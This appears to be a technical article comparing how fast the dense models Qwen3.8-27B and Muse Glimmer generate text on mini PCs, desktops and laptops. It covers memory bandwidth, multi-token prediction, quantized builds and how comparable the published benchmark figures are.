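AMD published its results on August 14, the day Qwen3.8-27B came out. The company measured up to 24.5 tokens per second on a GMKtec mini PC with the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip and 128 GB of memory, and up to 51.8 on a desktop with a Radeon AI PRO R9700. Each figure is an average of at least three runs on Windows. AMD calls the results preliminary and expects further software work to improve them.

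Both figures depend on MTP. Without it, the Ryzen chip could write at most 15 tokens per second with a 17 GB build. AMD found that drafting four tokens worked best on the Ryzen and two on the Radeon, so an owner who copies the setting from a different machine may lose some of the gain. AMD doesn't name the build or describe the prompts, and easily predicted text could have raised both speeds.

StorageReview tested four small desktops priced under $6,000. Corsair's FlexPrime V20C, at $3,999.99, was the fastest for a single user. Unlike the other three, it has a separate graphics card, Intel's Arc Pro B70. Intel (2026) lists the card with 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 608 GB per second. The V20C reached 55 percent of the ceiling implied by that bandwidth, while the Dell reached 69 percent of its own. The measured speeds may include the time spent reading the 8,192-token prompt, and Intel's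 software may also be less efficient. StorageReview's *Intel Arc Pro B70 Review* describes the card as Intel's most promising for desktop AI and, at times, its most frustrating.

The order changes when eight requests run at once:

| Machine | One request | Eight requests, total | Eight requests, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | 19.8 | 35.4 | 4.4 |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | 13.1 | 40.0 | 5.0 |
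| MSI EdgeMesa N | 13.0 | 39.8 | 5.0 |
| Dell Pro Precision GB10, 64 GB | 11.0 | 35.3 | 4.4 |

Bandwidth matters less when requests share each reading of the weights, so Corsair loses its advantage. The totals are still low compared with the RTX 5090, which would generate about 546 tokens per second across eight requests if each ran at the 68 tokens per second that gittensor-model-hub measured with 16 requests, although those prompts were short.

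The ASUS and MSI machines use the same RTX Spark chip as Dell's XPS 16 laptop. Bithrey (2026) notes in *Asus's Nvidia RTX Spark mini PC impressed me with its local AI* that the ASUS has faster graphics than any laptop with the chip. These laptops are therefore unlikely to run Qwen3.8-27B much faster than 13 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

### Which results can be compared

The fairest comparison in the main table is between the two MacBooks, because Meta used the same build, engine and prompts on both. The ASUS and MSI machines also ran the same software, and their results are nearly identical. Meta's RTX 5090 result is only roughly comparable with its MacBook results, because Meta used the same build but a different engine.

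The Corsair and Dell results are less comparable because the machines used different code for their graphics chips, though both ran Linux and read prompts of 8,192 tokens. StorageReview's Corsair review also compares the V20C with a 128 GB version of the Dell, which reached 11.2 tokens per second, so Corsair's lead is large over either version. The ASUS and MSI machines ran Windows, and Voltgrid News warns that their reviews don't give the prompt length for this test.

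AMD's results aren't directly comparable with StorageReview's. The Ryzen chip appears to be more than twice as fast as the Dell despite having slightly less memory bandwidth, but AMD used MTP, and the Dell's speed is what one would expect without it. Nvidia reports that MTP and other changes to llama.cpp together doubled the speed of Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 5090, so MTP could account for most of the apparent difference.

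### Why more memory doesn't make a dense model faster

StorageReview (2026) calls the choice between unified memory and VRAM the defining question for a desktop AI computer. Nvidia's DGX Spark has 128 GB of unified memory, four times as much as an RTX 5090, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* gives its bandwidth as 273 GB per second, less than a sixth of the RTX 5090's. The review also compares the Spark's graphics unit with the desktop RTX 5070, which has the same number of cores. The RTX 5070 reads 672 GB per second, which is fast enough for these models, but its 12 GB of memory is too small to hold them.

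A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so larger models run more slowly on the same computer. A dense model that filled the RTX 5090's 32 GB could generate up to 56 tokens per second, while one that filled the DGX Spark's 128 GB could generate only two.

Muse Glimmer shows the same effect at a smaller size. Classmethod's *I tried running Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer 30B on DGX Spark* points out that the uncompressed weights, at 59.55 GB, fit on this machine. But at that size the model can generate at most 4.6 tokens per second, compared with 16 for the 16.8 GB build. An owner who used the uncompressed weights would give up most of the speed to avoid a loss from compression that Meta puts at 1 percent on average.

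Extra memory also doesn't speed up a model that already fits. StorageReview found that the 64 GB and 128 GB versions of the Dell were equally fast until the 64 GB version ran out of memory. The extra space is useful for longer contexts, several users at once, and mixture-of-experts models. Sleeping Robots' *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo* reports 20 tokens per second for the 125-billion-parameter Flash-Next model on AMD's Ryzen AI Max platform. Qwen3.8-27B can't exceed 15 tokens per second on the same platform without speculative decoding, although it has less than a quarter as many parameters. Flash-Next needs only about 3.5 GB of weights for each token in the smaller copy that Willison tried.

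For this reason, people who run the dense models on such machines try to read less data per token or get more tokens from each read. *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, a build for a single DGX Spark, does both. It shrinks the model to 20.8 GB, keeping some parts at higher precision, and includes a quantized multi-token prediction (MTP) part.

### Both models on one laptop

No public test seems to have run Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B on the same laptop with the same engine. The closest comparison uses two desktop cards with the same memory bandwidth. Meta's 16.8 GB build of Muse Glimmer ran at 74.9 tokens per second on the RTX 5090, and ByteShape measured 78.6 tokens per second for a 16.3 GB build of Qwen3.8-27B on the RTX Pro 6000. Multiplying speed by file size gives about 1,260 GB per second for Muse Glimmer and 1,280 for Qwen3.8-27B, a difference of less than 2 percent.

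With equally good software and no drafter, the two models should write at nearly the same speed on a laptop, about 24 tokens per second on an M4 Max. At the default settings, Muse Glimmer would still finish most tasks sooner because its cache is smaller and its reasoning is shorter.
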